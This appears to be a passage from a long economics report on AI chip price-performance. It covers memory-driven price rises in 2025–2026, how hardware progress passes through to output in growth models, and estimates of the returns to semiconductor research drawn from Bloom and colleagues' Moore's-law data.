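The gain from lower precision is the easiest to estimate and the clearest case of a one-time gain. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and those two or three halvings give a four- to eightfold gain. Spread over ten years, that adds 15% to 23% a year to the growth of operations per second.

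Comparing two speed trends gives a similar answer. Rahman's trend for AI chips at a fixed 16 bits was 36% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. If the faster figure includes the move to shorter numbers, as seems likely, that move contributed about 18% a year. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink number formats further. Its 49% estimate for 2023 to 2025 adjusts for number length, so it largely excludes this gain.

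Gains from specialised circuits are harder to separate from the rest of hardware progress. Tensor cores gave a large gain when designers first added them, because they replaced general-purpose circuits that used much of their energy and area for things other than arithmetic. Designers can specialise circuits for other operations or devote more of the chip to tensor cores, but less waste remains once most of the silicon already does matrix arithmetic. These gains can recur, though probably in smaller steps.

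Larger chips and better packaging raise the speed of each unit more than they raise performance per dollar (H). A Blackwell processor joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. Doubling the silicon roughly doubles both its speed and its cost, so H stays about the same. Packaging still helps indirectly, because pieces in the same package exchange data faster and spend less time waiting. Manufacturers can keep enlarging packages for a while, but each chip then needs more power. A current AI chip uses around 1,000 watts according to Epoch AI, compared with 700 for an H100.

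That leaves smaller transistors, which have delivered repeated gains for half a century, but each new generation now costs more. Industry estimates put the price of a wafer at about $20,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre node and about 50% more for its new 2-nanometre node, though TSMC does not publish its prices. At Intel's old pace, a new node reduced the area of a transistor by 38%. With that reduction, a wafer that cost 50% more would make each transistor only 7% cheaper. If the area shrank by less than a third, transistors would get more expensive.

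More expensive transistors would matter less for AI chips than for the processors that Flamm studied. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic, make up only 13% of the component cost of AI chips from the four main US designers. If logic dies cost 50% more, the component cost would rise by about 7%, and halving the cost of a transistor would lower it by less than 7%. Denser transistors now help mainly by letting designers fit more computation beside a given amount of expensive memory.

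### Technical progress and market prices

Memory is now the largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, but they overlap if the other costs are uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips have more memory, so only part of the increase comes from higher prices.

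Epoch AI's two sets of estimates together suggest that cheaper production accounted for only part of buyers' gains in performance per dollar in 2025. Chips sold that year had about 3.1 times the total performance of those sold in 2024, while component spending rose 2.4-fold, so performance per dollar of components improved by roughly a third. Buyers, however, got 91% more performance per dollar, because chip prices rose much less than component costs. The ratio of sales to component spending fell from about 5.5 to 3.8, and it cannot keep falling indefinitely to improve price-performance. This calculation is rough because the two datasets cover slightly different companies and count chips at different moments.

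The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computation on the same chip. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange some rentals, bases its index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The index is more informative than advertised prices because most large rentals are private contracts.

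SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and video generation, combined with a shortage of memory. It estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some rental companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres, which tightened supply further.

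Higher prices then spread to new equipment. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), the increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Nvidia's flagship Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, and Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%*, both attribute the increases to the cost of memory. The largest buyers had already begun to plan for higher component prices. Microsoft's $190 billion investment outlook included about $25 billion for them, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*.

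A single 15% price rise cancels about six months of progress at the long-run trend of 32% a year. If prices rose 15% every year for the same performance, growth in H would fall from 32% to 15% a year.

### Which figure a growth model needs

Market prices are the right choice for a forecast of the next two or three years because they determine how many chips a budget will buy. A modeller who extended the 49% trend from 2023–2025 through 2026 would overstate the compute AI companies could afford, even if every new chip met its specifications.

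A single rise in prices has much less effect on the growth rate when measured over a longer period. Suppose chips improve by 32% a year at constant prices, and a shortage then permanently doubles the price of a given chip. Performance per dollar falls by 7% a year if measured over two years, but grows by 27% a year if measured over twenty. In a model that runs to the middle of the century, a shortage is therefore better treated as a lower starting value of H, with no change to the growth rate.

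A long-run growth rate should leave out only price rises that do not keep recurring. High profits attract competitors, and high memory prices pay for new memory factories, so neither is likely to push prices up at the same rate for decades. The rate should include costs that rise with every node, such as those of wafers and masks, because they use up labour and equipment each time. The best long-run figure would therefore be performance per dollar of production cost, excluding the seller's profit. Nobody publishes a long series of that kind for AI chips, so modellers have to infer it from prices averaged over several generations.

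Shortages are a further problem for models of AI-driven growth because they are most likely in the scenarios of greatest interest, where AI becomes more valuable and companies try to buy more compute. In 2026, that demand pushed up the price of each unit. Treating H as independent of spending means assuming that suppliers can meet any order at the going price. Modellers can relax that assumption by adding adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive.

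A constant growth rate is easier to defend as an average over ten years or more than as a description of any three-year period. Epoch AI's long-run estimates are about 32% or 33% a year, for GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and for AI chips since the early 2010s, while growth within 2023 to 2025 ranged from 6% to about 100%. But a change of technology raised these long-run averages. Progress in ordinary processors slowed after 2004, and AI developers moved to graphics chips, which were still improving quickly and suited their work. A modeller who extends the average for several more decades assumes that when progress in AI chips slows, buyers will again have something better to switch to.

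## How a fixed rate of hardware progress raises output in a growth model

The simplest way to use a hardware trend is to hold g_H constant indefinitely and calculate how much faster output grows as a result. The answer depends at least as much on compute's share of the economy's income as on g_H. Growth rates below are continuously compounded unless labeled annual.

### From new chips to the compute stock

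Hardware progress enters the model through investment. Let C be the compute stock, meaning the calculation that all installed chips can perform in a year, and let I be yearly spending on new chips. Then

change in C per year = H × I − δ × C

where δ (delta) is the fraction of capacity that disappears each year because chips fail or owners retire them. On a balanced growth path C grows at a constant rate, so the new capacity, H × I, has to grow as fast as the stock it adds to. If chips take a constant share of output, I grows as fast as output does, and therefore

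growth of C = growth of output + g_H

The depreciation rate drops out. Faster wear makes the stock smaller at every date but doesn't change how fast it grows.

H multiplies I in this equation, not C, so hardware progress makes each dollar of new equipment more productive but leaves installed equipment as it was. Economists call this investment-specific technical change. For example, an H100 installed in 2023 did not get faster when Blackwell chips went on sale. An economy that stopped buying chips would gain nothing from further hardware progress, and one that keeps buying them gains with a lag. With output growing 2% a year, H growing 30% a year and δ at 10%, each year's purchases equal 42% of the stock, and the average unit of capacity is about 2.4 years old.

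Progress also lowers the value of old chips. Suppose an H100 rents for $1.70 an hour (the contract price in October 2025), or about $15,000 a year, and power, cooling and space cost $3,000 a year. If better chips push the rent down by 30% a year, it falls below the running cost after about five years, and the owner switches the chip off even if it still works. If the rent falls by 10% a year instead, this takes 16 years.

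Buyers who expect newer chips to erode the value of their hardware will want more income from each chip while it lasts. Each year, a dollar of new hardware has to earn enough to cover interest, physical wear and that loss of value. With interest at 5% and wear at 10%, it has to earn 45 cents a year when H grows at 30%, but only 25 cents when H grows at 10%.

Modellers can easily count obsolescence twice. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, use a depreciation rate of 31.5% a year for computers. Official rates of this kind usually measure loss of value, which includes obsolescence. A model that counts capacity in FLOP should use only the rate at which chips stop running, because a chip that has lost half its price can still do as much computation as before. Setting the depreciation rate δ too high makes the compute stock too small but doesn't change long-run growth.

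### The pass-through to output

The next step is to put compute into a production function. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which each input has a fixed exponent and the exponents add up to one. In a competitive economy each exponent equals the share of income that the input earns. Take an economy where other capital (buildings, vehicles, ordinary machines) earns 40% of income, compute 3% and labour 57%:

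Y = K^0.40 × C^0.03 × L^0.57

Suppose the workforce is constant and no other technology improves. On a balanced growth path, other capital grows as fast as output and compute grows faster than output by g_H. The growth rate of output is the weighted sum of the growth rates of the inputs:

g_Y = 0.40 × g_Y + 0.03 × (g_Y + g_H)

Collecting the g_Y terms on the left gives 0.57 × g_Y = 0.03 × g_H, or

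g_Y = (0.03 / 0.57) × g_H

The fraction in brackets, the pass-through, equals compute's income share divided by the income share of labour that machines have not yet automated. Here it is 0.053, so ten percentage points of hardware growth add about half a percentage point to output growth.

Compute directly contributes 0.3 points of that half point, which is 3% of ten points. Nearly all the rest comes from other capital, because a richer economy builds more offices and machines, which raise output again. The compute stock turns over in a few years, but buildings take decades to catch up, so a forecast for the next ten years should use a figure closer to 0.3 than 0.5.

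Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derives the same result with two inputs. Information capital is the only one that accumulates, and everything else counts as labour. If α is capital's share of income, the pass-through is α/(1 − α). With compute at 3% of income, the pass-through is 3/97, so ten points of hardware growth add only about 0.3 points to output growth.

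The pass-through rises steeply as automation proceeds, because each task that moves from people to machines raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Other capital stays at 40% throughout the table.

| Compute's share of income | Labour's share | Pass-through | Output growth from ten points of g_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 59.8% | 0.003 | 0.03 points |
| 3% | 57% | 0.05 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 2 points |
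| 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 5 points |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 10 points |
| 40% | 20% | 2 | 20 points |

Raising g_H from 20% to 30% therefore has a negligible effect in the first row and a very large one in the last. Two modellers who disagree about hardware trends may get nearly the same forecast if both expect little automation, but if both expect a lot, the hardware rate could be the most important number they choose.

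The first row roughly matches AI chips today. On a balanced growth path, compute's share of income is close to the share of output spent on new chips, provided the interest rate is not far from the growth rate. Epoch AI's estimates of component spending and prices imply that AI chip sales were about $200 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.2% of world output. AI spending is far from a balanced path, so this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of compute's income share.

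A 3% share has to cover computing of every kind, and even then it may be too high for the past. With H growing at 30%, it implies that hardware alone added 1.6 points a year to output growth. Technology has raised output per person in rich countries by about 2% a year since long before computers existed, so hardware would account for most of that growth and leave little for other technologies. Either compute's share was smaller, or the computers most businesses bought improved more slowly, or the Cobb-Douglas form overstates the effect of cheap compute on output.

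Some forecasts imply that compute's share of income will rise quickly. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calibrates a model of rare productivity booms and finds that AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030, depending on the scenario. Cumulative GDP growth by then is 5 to 58 percentage points higher than otherwise. If compute's share of income matched AI's share of the economy, ten points of hardware growth would add 1.5 points to output growth at the low end and about 19 at the high end. The comparison is loose because some of the AI sector's income goes to wages and profits.

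### When compute's share does not stay fixed

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, compute can become a thousand times cheaper without its share of income changing. Each fall in price brings a proportional rise in use, so total spending on compute stays proportional to output. A constant share simplifies derivations, but a rising or falling share is just as possible.

How compute's share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, written σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ percent more of it per worker. Compute's share then rises if σ is above 1, because the extra use outweighs the lower price, and falls if σ is below 1.

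The pass-through equals the ratio of compute's share to labour's share, and it grows at (1 − 1/σ) times the growth rate of compute per worker. Suppose the economy with a 3% compute share is the starting point, and compute per worker grows at a constant 30% a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute's share after 20 years | After 40 years | Output growth from ten points of g_H: today | After 20 years | After 40 years |
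|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 9% | 22% | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 5.8 points |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |

With an elasticity of 1.25, only slightly above the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, the same hardware trend ends up contributing eleven times as much to output growth as it did at the start. The table understates the acceleration, because faster output growth would pay for more chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, hardware progress continues at the same rate, but its contribution to output growth gradually shrinks toward zero. Compute becomes so abundant that more of it is worth very little without people to use it, which is a version of the "weak links" argument.

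Nordhaus simulates the first case with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year. Growth is unremarkable until it "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Labour's share of income goes to zero, but wages still rise, by 200% a year in year 80, because total income grows faster than labour's share shrinks.

Substitution by consumers has a weaker effect. If people spend a growing share of their income on goods whose prices fall quickly, growth in total consumption rises towards the rate in the fastest-improving sector, but no further. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that those with the steepest price falls instead tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year.

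In the extreme case, as in Restrepo's model, compute does all the essential work and output grows as fast as compute. Growiec and colleagues reach the same result because companies can copy software onto every machine at almost no cost, so hardware is the only constraint. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) put this growth rate at 20% to 30% a year, based on Moore's law, and use rates from 5% to 40% in their simulations.

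The 20% to 30% growth rates are an assumption about how fast such an economy could expand. They don't follow from a fixed g_H, and Moore's law supports them only loosely. If compute grows faster than output by g_H, output can grow as fast as compute only if g_H is zero. With a positive g_H and a constant share of output going into chips, growth would be explosive, meaning it would keep accelerating. Growiec and colleagues recognise this and rule out unlimited hardware progress on physical grounds.

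### Tests for rising growth

Whether σ is above or below 1 is an empirical question. Nordhaus (final version 2021) proposed six tests of whether the US economy was heading for a singularity, which he defines for practical purposes as growth above 20% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of these tests, which it covers with five indicators, and adds seven more indicators. It updates the results every month.

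| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 | Left out: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive: up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
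| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Left out: the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Weakly positive | Mild for equipment, strong for software and R&D |
| Productivity accelerates outside the IT industries, a sign of unmeasured IT progress | Negative | Left out: no regular data on unmeasured gains |

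Nordhaus then estimated how long the two positive trends would take to matter, and concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, the US share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock.

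The Stanford group sees "no decisive evidence of transformation" either. Six of its twelve indicators are neutral, including all three measures of output and productivity growth. Four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence.

The "strong" ratings overstate the evidence, because the group compares each indicator with a range centred on the 2010 level of its earlier trend. An indicator that has simply kept rising since 2010 can therefore score as strong evidence. The group notes that capital's share "continues its historical upward trend", which began well before modern AI. Higher profit margins or housing costs can also raise that share, as Nordhaus acknowledged for housing. Information equipment's share of business equipment has only returned to its level in the early 2000s.

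These tests are reasonable evidence against an acceleration already under way, but they are much less informative about one that might start in ten years. Compute is a small part of total capital, and in the table above its income share rises only from 3% to 9% in twenty years even when σ is 1.25. Other changes in capital's share could easily hide an increase of that size.

The elasticity could change as well. Past estimates come from periods when machines took over some tasks and left the rest to people. Software that could do the remaining tasks would make compute a much closer substitute for labour, and data from before that change would not show it. A modeller can defend a value near 1 for recent decades, but using the same value for 2050 assumes that AI will still be unable to do those remaining tasks.

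### More chips and better chips

In every case so far, spending on chips has grown at the same rate as output, so compute outgrew output only because chips improved. Companies are now also buying far more chips. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that factor by the annual growth factor for performance per dollar gives the growth factor for spending. The table uses annual rates.

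| Growth in computing power sold | Growth in performance per dollar | Implied growth in spending | Part due to better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (2024 to mid-2026) | 49% (2023–2025) | 68% | 44% |
| 2.5-fold (2024 to mid-2026) | 32% (since the early 2010s) | 89% | 30% |
| 3.1-fold (2025 against 2024) | 91% (same years) | 62% | 57% |

The first two rows combine trends from different periods, so their splits are approximate. The third uses matching years, but buyers switched to Blackwell in those years, which makes the contribution from better chips look unusually large. In 2023, by contrast, computing power sold grew roughly sixfold a year while performance per dollar barely improved, so almost all the growth came from higher spending.

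Spending cannot keep rising at 68% a year for long, because from $200 billion in 2025 it would reach about a quarter of world output within ten years. Once spending grows only as fast as output, growth in compute falls from about 92% a year (the continuously compounded rate for a 2.5-fold annual increase) to around 30%. A modeller who used today's growth rate of total compute as the rate of hardware progress would set g_H about three times too high.

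More chips can still transform an economy without any hardware progress, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They hold hardware prices constant and suppose that AI can do everything a human worker does. Output depends on workers, human or digital, with an exponent of 0.7, and on other capital with an exponent of 0.3. The economy invests a fraction s of its output in digital workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year, the level they call explosive even if the rate is constant, when

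cost of one digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate the cost of a digital worker, they take 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, as a best guess of the computation in a human brain. They estimate that a dollar of hardware supplies about 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year, so a digital worker costs around $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. If equipment depreciates at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.

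The result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^16 FLOP per second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as the high end, a digital worker costs $150,000 and an economy would have to save everything it produces to satisfy the formula. They accept that 30% growth then looks unlikely at current prices. They also leave out the cost of robots and the effect of so much demand on chip prices, and both omissions make the condition look easier to meet than it is.

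If hardware becomes ten times cheaper, the required saving rate falls fivefold, from 100% to 20% on the high estimate and from 20% to 4% on the central one. If prices halve every two and a half years, the trend Erdil and Besiroglu cite, a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years. In their model, g_H therefore mainly determines how soon it becomes affordable to mass-produce digital workers, assuming someone has written software as efficient as the brain.

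### Compute and researchers in AI progress

Pass-through also depends on which output a modeller chooses to model. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, look at the output of AI research instead of GDP. They divide official US investment in computers by the price of a FLOP per second, subtract depreciation and add up the results to get a compute stock. The stock's enormous growth comes almost entirely from falling prices rather than rising investment.

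Computing resources double about every two years, while AI papers and patents double only about every ten. One proposed explanation is a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has an exponent of 0.2 and the number of computer scientists has an exponent of 0.8. These exponents come from the US research and development industry, where about 80% of value added goes to employees, rather than from a fit to AI progress. If compute doubles every two years and has an exponent of 0.2, research output doubles every ten.

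In this model, doubling the compute stock raises research output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Hardware has still contributed a great deal to AI because compute has doubled many times. But in this calculation, growth in compute accounts for the whole ten-year doubling of papers and patents, so any growth in the number of researchers should have made output double sooner.

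Other measures of AI progress fit less well. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks double every two and a half to three years on the scales that Douglas and Verstyuk use, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI research has been taking a larger share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If they are right, much of the recent acceleration came from redirecting hardware towards AI, and this shift can make up for slower hardware progress only until AI uses nearly all the hardware.

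## Returns to hardware research, estimated from Moore's law

A model in which hardware progress responds to research needs a value for r, the returns to research. The main estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the pace of Moore's law with the research behind it. The paper's best-known result is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The same data imply that r is about 5, far higher than in the other fields the paper studied.

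### Measuring progress and effort

Bloom and colleagues measure the output of chip research by the number of transistors on a processor, which they treat as a measure of density. The series since 1971 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they ignore yearly variation and assume that density grew by a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014. They acknowledge that some people thought Moore's law was slowing, but point out that a slowdown would strengthen their conclusion that research has become less productive. A slowdown would also lower r.

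Research input is harder to measure. The estimate starts with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, taken mostly from a database of company accounts. These include firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which were very important in the 1970s but are no longer widely known. Leaving them out would understate early research and overstate its later growth.

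Many of the companies also do research unrelated to chips. IBM, Toshiba and Samsung don't report how much they spend on semiconductor research, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the amount from patents. If a fifth of a conglomerate's US patents in a given period were in the semiconductor class, they counted a fifth of its research budget as semiconductor research.

Finally, they divided total spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. They converted spending on laboratory equipment into researchers at the same rate. The method also partly accounts for talent, because if companies hire the best people first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to measured effort.

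Measured this way, research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, but density grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. If each researcher had contributed as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, density would have been doubling about every 40 days instead of every two years.

### From an 18-fold rise to a value of r

With density in place of hardware efficiency, the Jones equation gives steady growth only if the boost from growing effort exactly cancels the drag from rising density:

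λ × 6.8% = β × 35%

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Then

β = 6.8 / 35 = 0.19

which they round to 0.2, and

r = λ/β = 35 / 6.8 = 5.1

Effort grows by about 14% in the two years that density takes to double, so each doubling needs about 14% more researchers than the one before to arrive on schedule. Density doubled almost 22 times between 1971 and 2014, and 22 successive increases of 14% compound to the 18-fold rise in effort.

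Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which may look like a strong assumption because researchers often duplicate each other's work. They defend it partly by arguing that dividing by wages already adjusts for less talented recruits, and that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually. They also say that economists have no agreed value to use instead. When they repeated the calculation with λ at 0.75, the measured fall in research productivity slowed from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. That lowers β to about 0.15, but r is still 0.75/0.146, or 5.1.

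Steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β. Equivalently, Bloom and colleagues note in slides from 2018 that the industry has to double its research effort about once a decade to keep up the same pace, whatever the value of λ.

However, modellers can't infer λ from the history of Moore's law, and some forecasts depend on λ. In the earlier example, a boom doubles research effort, r is 5, and the eventual gain is 32-fold. After ten years, density is 7.7 times what it would have been without the boom if λ is 1, but only 3.2 times if λ is 0.5. The estimate from Moore's law is therefore much more useful for forecasting the long-run gain from a larger research programme than for forecasting how soon that gain arrives.

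### Why productivity fell so fast in a field with high returns

The study is best known for its bleak result. The American Economic Association, which published it, wrote in *A dearth of ideas* (2020) that in the semiconductor industry "creativity seems to be slowing down". Readers might conclude that hardware research is a poor investment and that a growth model should give it a low r.

That conclusion rests on confusing how much harder chip research got each year with how much harder it got per unit of progress. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. When the growth rate is constant, research productivity has to fall exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, whatever the value of β. The 6.8% annual fall therefore measures only the growth of the industry's research effort. Estimating how much harder research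 got per unit of progress requires comparing that fall with the progress made over the same period.

For comparison, β can also be estimated for the American economy as a whole, with progress measured by total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs combined. Between 1930 and 2015, research productivity fell by 5.3% a year, more slowly than in semiconductors. But TFP grew by only about 1.5% a year, so the economy made far less progress for that decline. Dividing 5.3% by 1.5% gives a β of about 3.5 (3.4 with unrounded inputs) and an r of about 0.3.

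(For the whole economy, β is the fall in research productivity divided by TFP growth, rather than the growth of effort divided by TFP growth. TFP growth itself slowed over the period, so research productivity fell faster than effort rose. For Moore's law the two calculations give the same answer because Bloom and colleagues hold density growth constant.)

The last column below shows how much research effort must increase to keep the same growth rate after the technology doubles, assuming λ = 1.

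| Field and measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors: transistor density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5.1 | 1.14 times |
| US economy: TFP | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 11 times |
| Corn: yield, seed research only | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 147 times |
| Corn: yield, with crop protection research | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 23 times |
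| Wheat: yield, with crop protection research | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.3 | 13 times |
| US listed companies: sales, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |

Research productivity fell twice as fast in semiconductors as in the broader measure of wheat research, yet doubling chip density raised the research effort required by only 14%, while doubling wheat yields multiplied it by 13. Bloom and colleagues report that semiconductors had the smallest β of all their cases except a broad measure of cotton research, which has a negative β because it became more productive over time.

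According to the 2018 slides, chip research became less productive so quickly because companies expanded it so quickly. Bloom and colleagues think they did so probably because computing is useful almost everywhere, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to make more research worthwhile even as each researcher achieved less.

If chip research had grown at 4.3% a year, the estimated growth rate of American research effort as a whole since the 1930s, an r of 5.1 implies that density would have grown at about 22% a year in the long run. Research productivity would have fallen by only 4.3% a year, more slowly than in the whole economy, so the industry's researchers would have seemed more productive even though its chips would have been much worse.

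Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, objected to the word "harder" for much the same reason. By its count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, and the next doubling needed 25 times as many researchers as the first. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is a much larger step than going from one to two, so a 25-fold increase in researchers hardly seems surprising. That increase again works out to about 14% more researchers per doubling.

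The measured fall in research productivity also depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, and acknowledge that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors. The definition doesn't affect r, which depends only on how fast density and effort grew.

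### Whose research to count

With density growth fixed at 35%, every change in the estimate of r comes from the measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets in several ways. In the narrow count, they weight every company's budget by its share of semiconductor patents, even for specialists such as Intel. In the broad count, they include the specialists' budgets in full and weight only the conglomerates' budgets by patents. The broad count appears to be their baseline.

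Two further versions halve the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, which make memory or other kinds of chips. These firms' semiconductor patents may cover work that contributed little to Moore's law.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort growth per year | β | r | Extra effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 | 10% |
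| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 | 12% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 | 14% |
| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 31% |

A faster rise in effort means a lower r, because the same progress took more additional research. The rows differ less in r than in effort because r depends on growth rates. The 26-fold rise is more than three times the 8-fold one, but r falls only from 7.3 to 4.6.

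The narrow count depends heavily on how companies patent. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so the narrow count leaves out more than nine-tenths of Intel's research in 2010. That may be reasonable for a study of transistor density, if the omitted research went into how chips are organised rather than how small their parts are. But growth models need a value of r for hardware efficiency, and better-organised chips also deliver more calculation per dollar. For that purpose, the narrow count probably omits too much of the later research and makes r too high.

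Counting only Intel has the opposite problem. The case for it is that Intel and AMD made most of the processors on the standard chart of Moore's law. But Intel was a young company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the research spending in the baseline count. Its budget grew enormously afterwards partly because it became one of the industry's leaders, so that growth is a poor measure of how much harder it became to shrink a transistor. Intel also relied on equipment that other companies had developed. An r of 2.6 is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a serious estimate for the industry.

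The estimate of r depends as much on how much research is counted at the start of the period as on how much is counted at the end. In a draft from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 78-fold, or 10.1% a year, which would make r about 3.5. They had not yet used patents to divide up the budgets of large firms, and their data left out AT&T, IBM, Toshiba and other conglomerates that were already doing chip research in the 1970s. Intel's share of research spending in 1971 fell from 2.7% in the draft to 0.4% in the later version, so the estimate of total research in that year must have grown about sevenfold.

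Halving the weights has the same effect on a smaller scale. It raises the measured growth of effort in both the narrow and broad counts, which can happen only if the firms whose weights were halved made up a larger share of the total in 1971 than in 2014. Chip research therefore moved partly from conglomerates to specialists, and a count that follows only the specialists overstates the growth of research.

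The choice of wage matters less. The average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If so, the pay of an equally able researcher rose faster than the figures show. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues therefore added one percentage point a year to wage growth. Effort then grew by 5.8% a year, which raises r to 6.0. Dividing by GDP per person instead of a wage gives effort growth of 5.6% a year and an r of 6.3. In both cases β still rounds to 0.2.

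The counts that cover the whole industry and use patents to divide up budgets therefore give an r between 4.6 and 7.3. A value of 5 is near the lower end of that range, though the January draft shows that treating the 1970s differently could push the estimate well below it.

### Productivity of the chip industry in place of density

Bloom and colleagues also replaced density with total factor productivity (TFP) in American semiconductor manufacturing. TFP measures how much output factories get from their workers, machines and materials. Economists calculate that output by dividing sales by a quality-adjusted price index. In principle, TFP is closer than density to what growth models need because it accounts for costs.

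TFP is much noisier from year to year than density, so Bloom and colleagues smoothed the series. They compared each year's growth with research effort five years earlier, to allow time for research to reach the factory. They also made the comparison with and without equipment makers' research. Those firms belong to a separate industry in the official statistics, but their work can still raise productivity in chip factories if the price of a new machine doesn't reflect everything it can do.

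For 1975 to 2011, the online appendix gives a β of 0.3 under both alternative wage adjustments, which implies an r of about 3.3. Because β is rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, so r could be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.

Both alternatives also make effort grow more slowly than the ordinary college wage does. In the 2018 slides, research productivity in terms of TFP fell by 5.6% a year with the broad count of research and by 3.2% with the narrow one. The appendix's results imply that TFP grew by 13% to 18% a year. Combining these figures gives an r of 2.3 to 3.1 for the broad count and 4.1 to 5.5 for the narrow one. These conversions are rough because they combine results from two versions of the study.

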